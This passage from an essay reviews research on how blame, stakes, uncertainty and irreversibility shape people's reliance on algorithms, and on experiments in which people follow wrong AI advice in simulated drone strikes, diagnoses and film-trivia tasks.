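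Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that aversion to algorithms is stronger than the wish to avoid blame. That goes a little far, because nobody could blame the participants. The engineers were imaginary, and no boss would ask for reasons. The experiment shows that people don't hand a decision to an algorithm just because it is unpleasant, but it provides little evidence about people who expect angry colleagues and a lawsuit.

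There is some evidence that decision-makers can avoid blame by delegating to a machine. Maasland and Weißmüller review experiments in which someone delegates an unpopular decision to another person, and the people it hurts blame whoever carried it out. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found in a laboratory experiment that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. Unclear rules may make blame easier to avoid. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that teachers feel less answerable when nobody has said who must check the AI's output, because they can then use "the model suggested it" as an excuse.

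Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, came closer to varying accountability itself. They asked 410 Americans to estimate the value of a house they imagined owning. Some were deciding whether to sell it, while others had to report its value on a loan application, a figure that a lender could question. Participants then saw an estimate 6% below their own, from either an online algorithm or an estate agent, and could revise their answer.

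People deciding whether to sell gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.53. People applying for a loan gave it 0.72, and gave the human agent's advice only 0.58. So the pressure to justify a figure attracted people to the algorithm, probably because its estimate looked objective. In a follow-up experiment, people aiming to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than people aiming to be accurate.

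The algorithm lost its advantage when loan applicants learned that the adviser's estimates were accurate 90% of the time. That information raised the weight they gave a human's advice from 0.58 to 0.79 but left the weight they gave the algorithm's at about 0.7. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that accountable people examine an adviser more critically, and that a 90% record draws their attention to an algorithm's mistakes but reassures them about a human. The pattern is only just significant at the usual threshold on a two-sided test. Accountability also differed only slightly, with loan applicants rating the pressure to justify themselves at 3.82 out of 7 and people deciding whether to sell rating it at 3.44.

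### Defensive decisions and the moral crumple zone

Fear of blame is common even in organisations that don't use AI. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019), in *C. Y. A.*, call a decision defensive when a manager chooses an option that protects the manager over the one that is best for the organisation. They surveyed about 950 managers in a public administration, who described roughly a quarter of their most important recent decisions as defensive. The true share may be higher, because few people like admitting to such choices.

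The survey wasn't about algorithms, but it suggests that a defensive manager deciding whether to use one would look for the option her colleagues consider normal. In the 2026 German experiment, the consultant's advice would have been a familiar defense if the company failed. Some students may have thought of this, which could explain part of the consultant's greater popularity at high stakes, but the researchers didn't ask about blame.

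Blame can also fall on people who had limited control over the automated system that failed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this role after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human.

One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island accident. Operators made serious mistakes and received much of the blame, but a light on their control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots who seldom flew by hand at that height suddenly had to do so with unreliable readings. Many accounts of the crash focused on what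 the pilots then did wrong.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found a similar tendency in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. People read about a pedestrian killed by a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine. When only one made an error, people put more blame on whichever had made it, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. This is weaker than Elish's claim, since the human in these stories really had made a mistake. It still suggests that people pay less attention to a machine's faults when a human has also made an error.

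A crumple zone gives an operator who expects to take the blame for a system's failures reason to distrust it, even if it is accurate. The executives who bought the system may feel safer because the operator would be blamed instead of them. They may insist on keeping a "human in the loop" who has only seconds to check each recommendation, which makes that person responsible for bad decisions but does little to prevent them.

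### When blame repels and when it protects

People who must answer for their decisions are likely to avoid an algorithm when their audience sees human judgment as normal. If a new system causes harm, for example, the victims could point to the decision to adopt it. Accountability also pushes professionals away from an algorithm when following it makes them look replaceable. Following the algorithm protects people from blame once its use is accepted practice, when its advice looks more objective than a person's, or when a record would show that they saw a warning and ignored it.

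Blame for following an algorithm can change even if the algorithm becomes no more accurate. The law professor Sara Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that, for now, the safest course for doctors is to use AI to confirm their own judgment. She expects that jurors may come to see following an AI as the reasonable choice as accuracy improves and more doctors use it. A doctor who overrode it would then have to justify doing so. Fear of blame is an unreliable safeguard because blame follows custom. It can delay the adoption of a safe but unfamiliar system, while users of a dangerous one can escape blame because everybody else has adopted it.

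Blame also stops becoming a stronger deterrent once the stakes are high enough. A person can lose a job, a reputation or their freedom, but the penalty for a mistake that kills a million people can hardly be much worse for them than the penalty for one that kills a hundred. After a mistaken nuclear launch, there might be no court left to hold anyone responsible. Blame influences a surgeon or a bail judge partly because they expect to be questioned, and that expectation is weakest for the largest disasters.

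## When more caution at higher stakes is justified

Fear, dread and blame can all make people more reluctant to use an algorithm as the stakes rise. A simple model of the choice, with complications added one at a time, can help us judge whether that reluctance is justified.

### Why stakes alone cannot reverse the choice

Suppose again that an algorithm fails at a job 30% of the time and a human 40%, and that each failure causes a loss of L, whoever makes it. The human's average loss is 0.1L higher, so the algorithm's advantage grows with L.

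A dislike of risk doesn't change this. Cautious people often accept a worse average in return for protection against the worst result, but choosing the human gives no such protection, because the loss from a failure is L either way. If u is how much someone values each result, the algorithm's advantage is 0.1 × (u(success) − u(failure)), which is positive for anyone who prefers success. The statistician Leonard Savage included a related principle in his axioms of rational choice. As the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) explains in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the size of a prize should not affect which event a person prefers to stake it on.

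People may reasonably doubt the algorithm's 30% failure rate, but ordinary doubt applies equally at every L. They should choose the algorithm for both trivial and grave jobs if they expect it to fail 35% of the time after allowing for every doubt, and the human for both if they expect it to fail 45% of the time.

Doubt about an algorithm's accuracy can justify using it at low stakes but not at high ones if it is also cheaper or more convenient. Suppose it saves €5 per job, and the user expects it to fail 45% of the time, compared with 40% for the alternative. If each failure costs €L, the extra failures cost an average of €0.05L per job, so the algorithm is worth using only when L is below €100. A person who lets an app pick a restaurant but not a cancer treatment may be reasoning this way. The students in the 70-versus-60 experiments had no such reason, since neither option cost them anything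 to use.

### When an algorithm's failures are worse

An algorithm may fail less often than a human but do more damage when it fails. If the algorithm fails 30% of the time and the human 40%, and their average failures cause harm A and H, the algorithm is preferable only if 0.3A < 0.4H, so A must be less than 4/3 of H. This limit is the ratio of the human's failure rate to the algorithm's. An algorithm that fails a tenth as often as a human is therefore preferable only if its average failure is less than ten times as harmful.

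A few disasters can cancel the algorithm's advantage. Suppose each human failure does harm L, as do most of the algorithm's failures, but a fraction f of the algorithm's failures do harm 100L. The algorithm's average failure then does harm L × (1 + 99f), which stays below 4/3 of L only while f is below 1 in 297. Because the algorithm fails in 30% of jobs, one disaster in about 990 jobs is enough to erase its ten-point lead. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 jobs would have a 36% chance of containing no disaster, so a good success rate over a fairly long trial could easily hide the problem.

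The possibility of a failure 100 times worse than usual is a reason for extra caution at high stakes in particular, because trivial jobs leave little room for one. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening at most. A program that sets drug doses could give a patient ten times the right amount. Doctors make such errors too, so a fair comparison has to include the worst failures of both.

### Failures at every site at once

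A single model may also run at many sites and fail at all of them at once. If people run 1,000 sites, and each site independently has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, there will be ten failures a year on average. If one model runs every site and has a 0.5% chance each year of failing everywhere, the average is five, but all 1,000 sites fail together when it does.

With people in charge, between 3 and 20 sites would fail in more than 99 years out of 100, and the chance of losing every site in any given year would be 1 in 10^2000. With the model, all 1,000 sites would fail in one year out of 200 on average, and none would fail in the other years. Over 50 years, the chance of losing every site at least once would be 22%.

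If a failed site did the same harm however many others had failed, the model would still be the better choice. But a joint failure often does more harm than the same number of scattered ones. Patients can leave a failed hospital for the next one, unless it has failed too. Some analysts proposed the formula N^α for the social harm of accidents, and it gives a rough idea of how much this matters if N is the number of sites that fail together. With α = 1.2, the expected harm is about 20 for the model (0.005 × 1,000^1.2) and about 16 for the people. The two are equal when α is about 1.15, which counts losing all the sites together as 2.8 times as bad as losing them one by one.

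Someone who runs a single site has no reason to worry about joint failure, because their choice is between a 1% risk and a 0.5% risk. Economists and computer scientists call the spread of one system across many users algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off. Caution about joint failure therefore has to come from someone responsible for all the sites, such as a regulator.

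Using different models at different sites would help if the models failed independently, but they may not. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

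Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that shared errors are especially dangerous for "defence in depth", a safety design that stacks several safeguards on the assumption that they fail under different conditions. A second model that checks the first is one such safeguard. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

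These figures probably overstate the contrast with people. The study did not include human test-takers, who would also agree more often than random picks because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Doctors who trained on the same guidelines make some of the same mistakes. The 60% also measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Real experts are less independent than the people at the 1,000 sites, and using several different models would be less uniform than using one.

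### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher gave a formal reason to delay some decisions. Developing a wild area is hard to undo, and the area's value as wilderness may become clearer with time. Preserving it now leaves both choices open. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* sets out a simplified version of their model and concludes that the chance to wait adds value only if the decision-maker is uncertain, cannot reverse the choice, and can learn something by waiting. The argument compares average outcomes, so it holds even for people who don't mind risk.

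Suppose a hospital must choose between its specialists, who succeed in 60 jobs out of 100, and a program that is equally likely to succeed in 74 or in 50. The program's average is 62. After a year, the hospital will find out which kind of program it is, either from its own use or from other hospitals. The expected successes per 100 jobs in each of two years are:

| What the hospital does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
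|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the specialists for good | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Waits a year, learns nothing, then adopts | 60 | 62 | 122 |
| Adopts the program for good now | 62 | 62 | 124 |
| Waits a year, learns, then chooses | 60 | 67 | 127 |
| Adopts now, learns, and can switch back | 62 | 67 | 129 |

The 67 is the average of 74, if the program turns out to be good, and 60, if it turns out to be bad and the hospital relies on its specialists. If adopting the program means dismissing the specialists and losing their skills, the hospital does better by waiting. If waiting were not an option, it would do better to adopt the program immediately, because 124 is more than 120.

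The table also shows that waiting without learning is worse than adopting at once, and that a reversible trial is better than waiting. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that the value of keeping the option open can't exceed the value of the information involved, though some of his conclusions need changing when partial steps are possible.

Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, stressed that an irreversible choice may still be the right one, because irreversibility affects the balance of costs and benefits but doesn't settle it. He also described how two irreversibilities can favor opposite choices in climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, while greenhouse gases stay in the air if it turns out to be severe. The same conflict arises in medicine. If the program is good, the year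 of waiting means 14 fewer successes per 100 jobs, and some of those patients may die.

A limited trial is an option between waiting and full adoption. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of firms adopting AI, treats a pilot as a small investment in learning that leaves the larger decision open. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about a technology's risks over time. In their model, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly.

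But a pilot in a few wards could easily miss the one-in-990 disaster, and when a single failure would kill thousands, even a pilot is irreversible. Evidence also goes out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety knowledge that loses part of its value whenever AI becomes more capable. If half its value survives each step in capability, an eighth survives three steps. In that model, pausing to study a system before moving on is best if knowledge keeps its full value and research is equally productive at every stage. Otherwise the planner has to weigh the future danger that an early pause removes against the danger that continues during it.

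### Unknown odds

So far the model has included a best estimate of each failure rate, but not how firm that estimate is. Ellsberg argued that many sensible people care how firm an estimate is. In his example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A person wins $100 by drawing the colour they bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer to draw from the known urn.

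No set of probabilities can explain both preferences. Someone who prefers the known urn for both colors would have to believe that the other urn holds fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones, yet it holds 100 balls. Ellsberg attributed these preferences to ambiguity, which is high when information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. Some people kept their choices even after he showed them the contradiction. One of them was Savage, whose own axioms those choices violate.

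Ellsberg proposed that such people score each option by mixing its best estimate with the worst estimate they still find reasonable:

score = ρ × best estimate + (1 − ρ) × worst reasonable estimate

Here ρ is their confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1. Suppose a program's success rate is probably 70% but could reasonably be as low as 40%, while a human's is firmly known to be 60%. The program scores 40 + 30ρ, so it beats the human only if ρ is above two-thirds.

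Under the formula, making a failure a thousand times worse doesn't change which option scores higher, unless it also makes people trust their estimates less. Ellsberg thought higher stakes might have that effect. He imagined a cautious person who says of his best guess, "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies", but asks about the worst case when the stakes are important. A critic would answer that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities, so the cautious person counts them twice. Ellsberg defended the rule because it favours actions that turn out tolerably even if the estimate is wrong, but he did not claim to have proved that it is the best way to decide.

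Ambiguity is not a permanent reason to avoid an algorithm, because evidence can reduce it. In Ellsberg's example, seeing a sample of balls raises confidence (ρ) from 1/4 to 3/4, which raises the uncertain bet's score from 0.5 to 1.5, close to the known bet's score of 2. Similarly, a program that scores 55 when ρ is 0.5 would score 64 and beat the human if trials raised ρ to 0.8.

The rule also favours whatever people already do, because familiar risks feel better known. Ellsberg warned that this confidence may be self-deceptive. A hospital that has never counted its doctors' errors is also guessing at how often they fail, so it should apply the same discount for uncertainty to doctors and algorithms.

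Dislike of ambiguity probably doesn't make people more careful about catastrophes. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018), in *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, found the usual aversion for moderately likely gains, but mostly not for losses or unlikely events, and a catastrophe is an unlikely loss. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, suggests that people in urn experiments are wary because somebody else knows what is in the urn, and avoiding a bet against a better-informed person is sensible. When Chen removed that imbalance but left the odds unknown, participants preferred the ambiguous bet. Buyers of an AI system face the same imbalance if the seller has seen failure reports that they haven't, so they have good reason to hold back until they see the reports.

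### What a test is worth

Suppose a program's true success rate is equally likely to be 70% or 50%, and a human's is 60%. Without more information, both options succeed 60% of the time on average. If a perfect test revealed the program's true rate, the user would choose the program if its rate were 70% and the human if it were 50%. The user's average success rate would then be 65%, the midpoint of 70% and 60%.

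The test therefore raises the chance of success by five percentage points, which is worth 0.05L. If the test costs 1,000, it is worth running only when L is above 20,000. L should include the amount at risk in every decision the test informs, so a hundred jobs with 200 at risk in each reach the threshold.

The threshold depends on what people already know and how good the test is:

| Situation | Gain from the test | Pays when L exceeds |
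|---|---|---|
| 70% or 50% equally likely, perfect test | 5 points | 20,000 |
| 70% or 50% equally likely, test right 80% of the time | 3 points | 33,333 |
| 90% sure that the rate is 70%, perfect test | 1 point | 100,000 |
| Rate is either 70% or 62% | none | never |

In the last row, the program beats the human whatever the test result, so the result can't change the decision and demanding the test only causes delay.

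In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the evidence people demand should depend on how serious a mistake would be. For example, a manufacturer should be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb test would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

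In the model, wrongly adopting a 50% program and wrongly rejecting a 70% one are each ten points worse than the right choice, so a person should adopt the program whenever it is more likely than not to be the 70% one, however large L is. Higher stakes make it worth spending more to find out before deciding, but they raise the required probability only if a wrong adoption becomes worse than a wrong rejection. If it is nine times as bad, a person should be at least 90% sure that the program is good before adopting it.

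These calculations depend on an accurate estimate of L. *Dark Speculation* (2025) examines what happens when a regulator greatly overestimates how likely or how severe a catastrophe is. In the example, someone who believes the loss would be 20,000 when it would be 2,000 would pay 1,000 for a test worth 100.

### Asking for evidence and refusing it

When someone chooses a human over an algorithm, a single choice can't distinguish evidence-seeking caution from refusal. A person showing evidence-seeking caution chooses the human for now, knows what evidence is missing, and would switch if that evidence favored the algorithm, whereas a person who refuses would choose the human regardless of the algorithm's record. An experiment can separate the two only by varying the evidence.

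Research suggests that evidence of a system's reliability sways some people more than others. In the experiments in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), people took more advice from decision aids with higher stated and observed accuracy. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), participants made national security decisions and could change their answers after seeing an AI's. People with above-average trust in AI were substantially more likely to switch when they learned that the system had been extensively tested. This information mattered less to people with low trust. The study measured trust instead of assigning it, so something else about the low-trust group, such as having little experience with AI, could explain the difference. But if the pattern is general, good test results will mostly reassure people who were already fairly willing to use the system.

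Refusing to use an algorithm can also be reasonable when nobody can run the test that would show whether it is safe enough. To be 95% confident that a system causes a disaster less than once in a million uses, testers would need to observe about three million uses without a disaster. Current safety tests for advanced AI also have weaknesses. A person who rejects an AI for such a task can still say what evidence is missing and ask for the same evidence about the humans who would do the task instead.

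### Valuing a human decider for its own sake

The model includes only successes and failures, but people may also reasonably care about who decides. A defendant may want to explain himself to a judge who can understand what prison means, even if a program would make fewer mistakes.

A fixed preference for a human decider matters less as the stakes rise, because the harm from the human's extra mistakes eventually outweighs it. Growing distrust is justified only if the value of having a human decide grows faster than that harm. This is plausible in a criminal trial, since a person facing life in prison may care far more about a human hearing than a person facing a fine would. It is less plausible for a tumour scan, where most patients probably want the right answer above all.

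The argument is also stronger for people who choose for themselves. A patient who prefers a doctor with a 60% success rate to a program with a 70% rate bears the extra risk personally. A hospital manager who makes the same choice for everyone causes ten more failures per 100 patients, and some of those patients would have chosen the program. The manager could ask patients what they prefer, but the question would need to include both success rates.

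## What people do when an AI advises them on a grave decision

The German experiments asked students whether a program or an expert should do a job, but in hospitals and armies, a person usually makes the decision after seeing an AI's advice. Distrust can protect anyone there only if people still act on it then. In most experiments on this, they do so only weakly. People who are unsure of their own judgment often adopt the AI's answer, even when they imagine that lives depend on it, and raising the stakes changes this only a little.

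Algorithm aversion leads people to reject correct advice from an AI, which is called underreliance. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies, leads them to follow wrong advice, which is called overreliance. The same person can show both, for example by rejecting a program in a questionnaire and then obeying it at work.

### What people say and what they then do

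Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. In every country, a strong majority preferred the human.

People's answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to how they use advice. According to Sunstein and Gaffe, Jennifer Logg and Rachel Schlund found in a 2024 working paper that people used algorithmic advice more consistently when making real judgments than when making hypothetical choices. Sunstein and Gaffe note that people might tell a survey they want a human to screen travellers for security risks, but they question whether an official with an accurate algorithm would ignore it. They add that nobody yet knows whether the gap between hypothetical and real choices is equally wide in all situations,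 so it may be narrower for grave ones. Himmelstein and Budescu also found that geopolitical forecasters' stated preferences between human and algorithmic advice had no effect on how they used it.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the surveys. People asked in a survey who should decide may picture a competent doctor or judge as the alternative to the AI. Someone reading an AI's advice is considering one particular answer, and the alternative is often their own guess. They can want humans to make grave decisions and still think the AI is probably right about this one.

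### Simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far a useless AI adviser could sway people who took a life-or-death task seriously. In the first experiment, 135 students played the operator of an armed drone. The researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does. They also told the students that letting an enemy go would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

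In each of 12 rounds, the student saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. A humanlike robot gave its view, the student answered again, and then the student chose whether to fire. The robot had told the student that it could process such images but could make mistakes. In fact it did not process them, and it disagreed with the student in half of the rounds regardless of the right answer.

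Students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed, and kept it in 98.8% when the robot agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but in the rounds where the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. Over all rounds the loss was about half as large, because accuracy barely fell when the robot agreed. When the robot disagreed, students' decisions about whether to fire went against their first identification in 61.9% of cases.

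The results were worse in the second experiment, which was run online with 423 Americans. Participants reversed their answer in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is below chance. The robot's appearance mattered little. Participants reversed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a talkative humanlike robot and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box.

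Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but participants had no easy way to discover that the robot was useless, since nobody told them which answers were right. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time and a good robot 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 34% of rounds, or about four in 12. In about one session in five they will disagree six or more times, so six disagreements are only weak evidence against the robot. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who rated it further above themselves deferred to it more often.

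In both experiments, people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they resisted the robot's advice somewhat more when it favoured killing. The experiments can't show whether higher stakes make people defer more or less, because every participant faced the same stakes. They also can't show whether people defer more to a machine than to a person, because no human gave advice. The participants weren't trained operators, and the memory task does not resemble the way armies identify targets.

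### Raising the stakes

Two recent studies varied the stakes, and their results point in opposite directions. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), online participants (52 after exclusions) were asked to diagnose an invented bone disease from X-rays of virtual creatures. They judged 40 images alone, then saw the same images in a different order, each with an AI's diagnosis. The AI misdiagnosed 12 of the 40.

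In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and its treatment carried little risk. Participants expected a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive, and participants expected a £4.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone eventually received the full £4.50. Johnson expected people with more at stake to examine the AI's advice more critically.

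The high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis (d = 0.44) but was no more accurate, and it followed the AI's wrong advice more often than the low-stakes group did (r = 0.27). An r of 0.1 is considered small and 0.3 medium. With only 52 people, an r of 0.27 barely reaches the usual threshold for significance.

The extra time also seems to have helped less when the stakes were raised. When low-stakes participants had first answered correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, those who took longer were more likely to stand by their answer. An increase of one standard deviation in decision time roughly tripled the odds. Johnson's estimates imply that raising the stakes cancelled this benefit almost exactly. The estimates fit better with extra thought making no difference in the raised-stakes group than with Johnson's description, that people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they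 thought. Johnson suggests that the task may have left people too unsure to check their own judgment, or that they may have wanted to share responsibility with the AI, a motive close to the fear of blame.

The manipulation of stakes was weak, however. Both groups rated the importance of the diagnosis at a median of 5 out of 5. Either the scale had no room to show a difference, or both groups took the task equally seriously and differed only in the bonus and the accuracy it required. The accuracy requirement could explain the result, because someone who needs to be right 90% of the time on a hard task may accept any help available.

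*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with a much larger sample of 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The advice came from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all of them wrong. The researchers chose questions the model tended to get wrong because following an AI that is usually right would be sensible. Participants could always decline to answer.

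People who could consult the AI rarely declined to answer. In the first experiment, they withheld an answer to 6% of the questions, compared with 36% among people without AI. A replication found 3% and 44%. In the second study, the AI raised people's average confidence in their answers from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

The last three studies added money. Half of the participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 3, a reminder of these payments appeared with every question. The results were as follows (the last column is what remains after the other two):

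| Condition in Study 3 | Withheld an answer | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Having money at stake made people more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice on 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27, and got more answers right. But they still withheld an answer only a fifth as often as people who had no AI. By these averages, someone with money at stake would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to withhold an answer, but they found no sign of this in any of their three studies. Money raised that willingness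 by a few points with or without the AI, though not every increase was statistically significant.

Marcoccia's team provides the stronger evidence on the direction of the effect, because its samples were more than ten times as large and it found the fall in reliance repeatedly. Higher stakes probably make people somewhat warier of advice, at least when they can decline to answer, whereas Johnson's participants had to give a diagnosis every time. But ten cents is a tiny stake, wrong answers about film trivia harm nobody, and the researchers don't know whether larger sums or a threat to people's reputations would have more effect. In both studies, stakes had much less effect than the AI's advice.

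Being willing to say "I don't know" matters especially for grave decisions, because when the evidence is poor and a mistake is irreversible, the best response is often to wait and find out more. People are less likely to do that if a fluent answer makes them feel they already know enough.

### Nurses, cadets and aircraft spotters

Professionals do not necessarily judge advice better than students and online volunteers do. The national security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues discounted good advice and became less accurate as a result. Studies of nurses and officer cadets show that resistance to advice depends heavily on the task.

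In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers describe their study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed historical intensive-care cases. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10, and did well if they gave higher ratings to the patients who had needed emergency care. Some saw an AI's prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care.

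Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of 100% would mean that the nurses could not tell the two groups of patients apart, so a larger loss implies that they worried more about the wrong patients. Misleading predictions made nurses fail even on some cases that they handled easily alone, so knowing how to do the task did not protect them. Further analyses suggest that the nurses were still trying but could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. These figures describe the extremes, nearly all the participants were students, and no real patient was at risk.

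The clearest counter-evidence comes from an experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy, described in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues. Officer cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 filmed scenes in which a stranger produced an object, such as a rifle or a camera, and had to decide in each one whether to shoot. Some scenes had text labels like those image-recognition software adds, and some labels were wrong.

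Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly affected the decisions of the first 54 cadets. The researchers thought the footage might have been too clear for labels to matter, so they blurred it and tested 27 other cadets. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but labels still made no significant difference. Cadets remained confident even when their decisions were wrong.

This result is encouraging for anyone worried that wrong labels will lead soldiers to shoot. But the cadets often mistook an unusual-looking camera for a weapon, and correct labels did not clearly prevent those mistakes. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect. And the labels described what was on the screen without recommending an action, which probably makes them easier to ignore than a robot that argues.

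*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* compares AI and human advisers, which the drone experiments did not do. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

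Participants switched to the adviser's answer in 23% of rounds. If the recommendation was wrong half the time, it would contradict the participant's answer in about half the rounds, so people probably gave way in a little under half of disagreements. The thoroughly trained human was the most persuasive adviser, but among advisers still in training, the AI was more persuasive than the human. Telling participants that an AI had completed its testing raised switching by less than two percentage points on average, so most people who followed the tested system would apparently have followed the untested one too.

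Switching answers was most common among people who knew a little about AI, at 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias caused by shallow knowledge. The measure doesn't quite show that, because it also counts people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. There is better evidence that knowledge helps among participants who had done badly in practice. Those with little background in AI used the advice correctly only about half the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that fairly junior military staff do this kind of work and would not judge very differently, but they did not test any.

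### When distrust gives way

The best-supported condition for deferring to an AI is uncertainty about one's own judgment. In the first drone experiment, people who deferred had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100, while people who kept their own decision had rated it at 66. In the aircraft survey, participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time. The Australian cadets relied on what they saw and ignored the labels.

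People reasonably take more advice when they are unsure, but this means they distrust an AI least when its advice most needs checking. Grave decisions often come with poor information, like an ambiguous radar signal or a patient with conflicting symptoms. The German experiments removed this difficulty by telling students exactly how often the program and the expert succeeded. In practice, high stakes may make people warier of an AI while the accompanying uncertainty makes them rely on it more.

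A lack of feedback also helps keep wrong advice persuasive. Participants in Dietvorst's experiments were less likely to choose a model after they had watched it make mistakes, whereas nobody in the drone experiments learned that the robot was wrong. Holbrook and colleagues point out that people who sort casualties in an emergency or judge a stranger's intentions often can't know the outcome when they decide. But Johnson's participants still followed wrong advice in the main task after seeing the AI's wrong diagnoses alongside the right answers during practice. Knowing that a system is wrong 30% of the time doesn't let people identify which of its answers are wrong.

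The evidence about time pressure is weaker. In the harder rounds of the aircraft survey, participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit (seven seconds instead of ten) and a more obscured aircraft. The rise was about the same for human advice. Participants in the drone experiments had unlimited time to answer and still deferred to the robot in most of the rounds where it disagreed with them. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which people who consulted an erring AI became less accurate and more confident whether or not they were short of time. More time alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

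People were only slightly more careful when they had to ask for advice than when it was already on the screen. In the final study by Marcoccia and colleagues, the advice appeared automatically. Without money at stake, people withheld an answer to 1% of questions and got 7% right, compared with 2% and 11% in the previous study, where they had to ask. The difference is small because most people ask for the advice even if they distrust it, and once they have seen it they usually use it.

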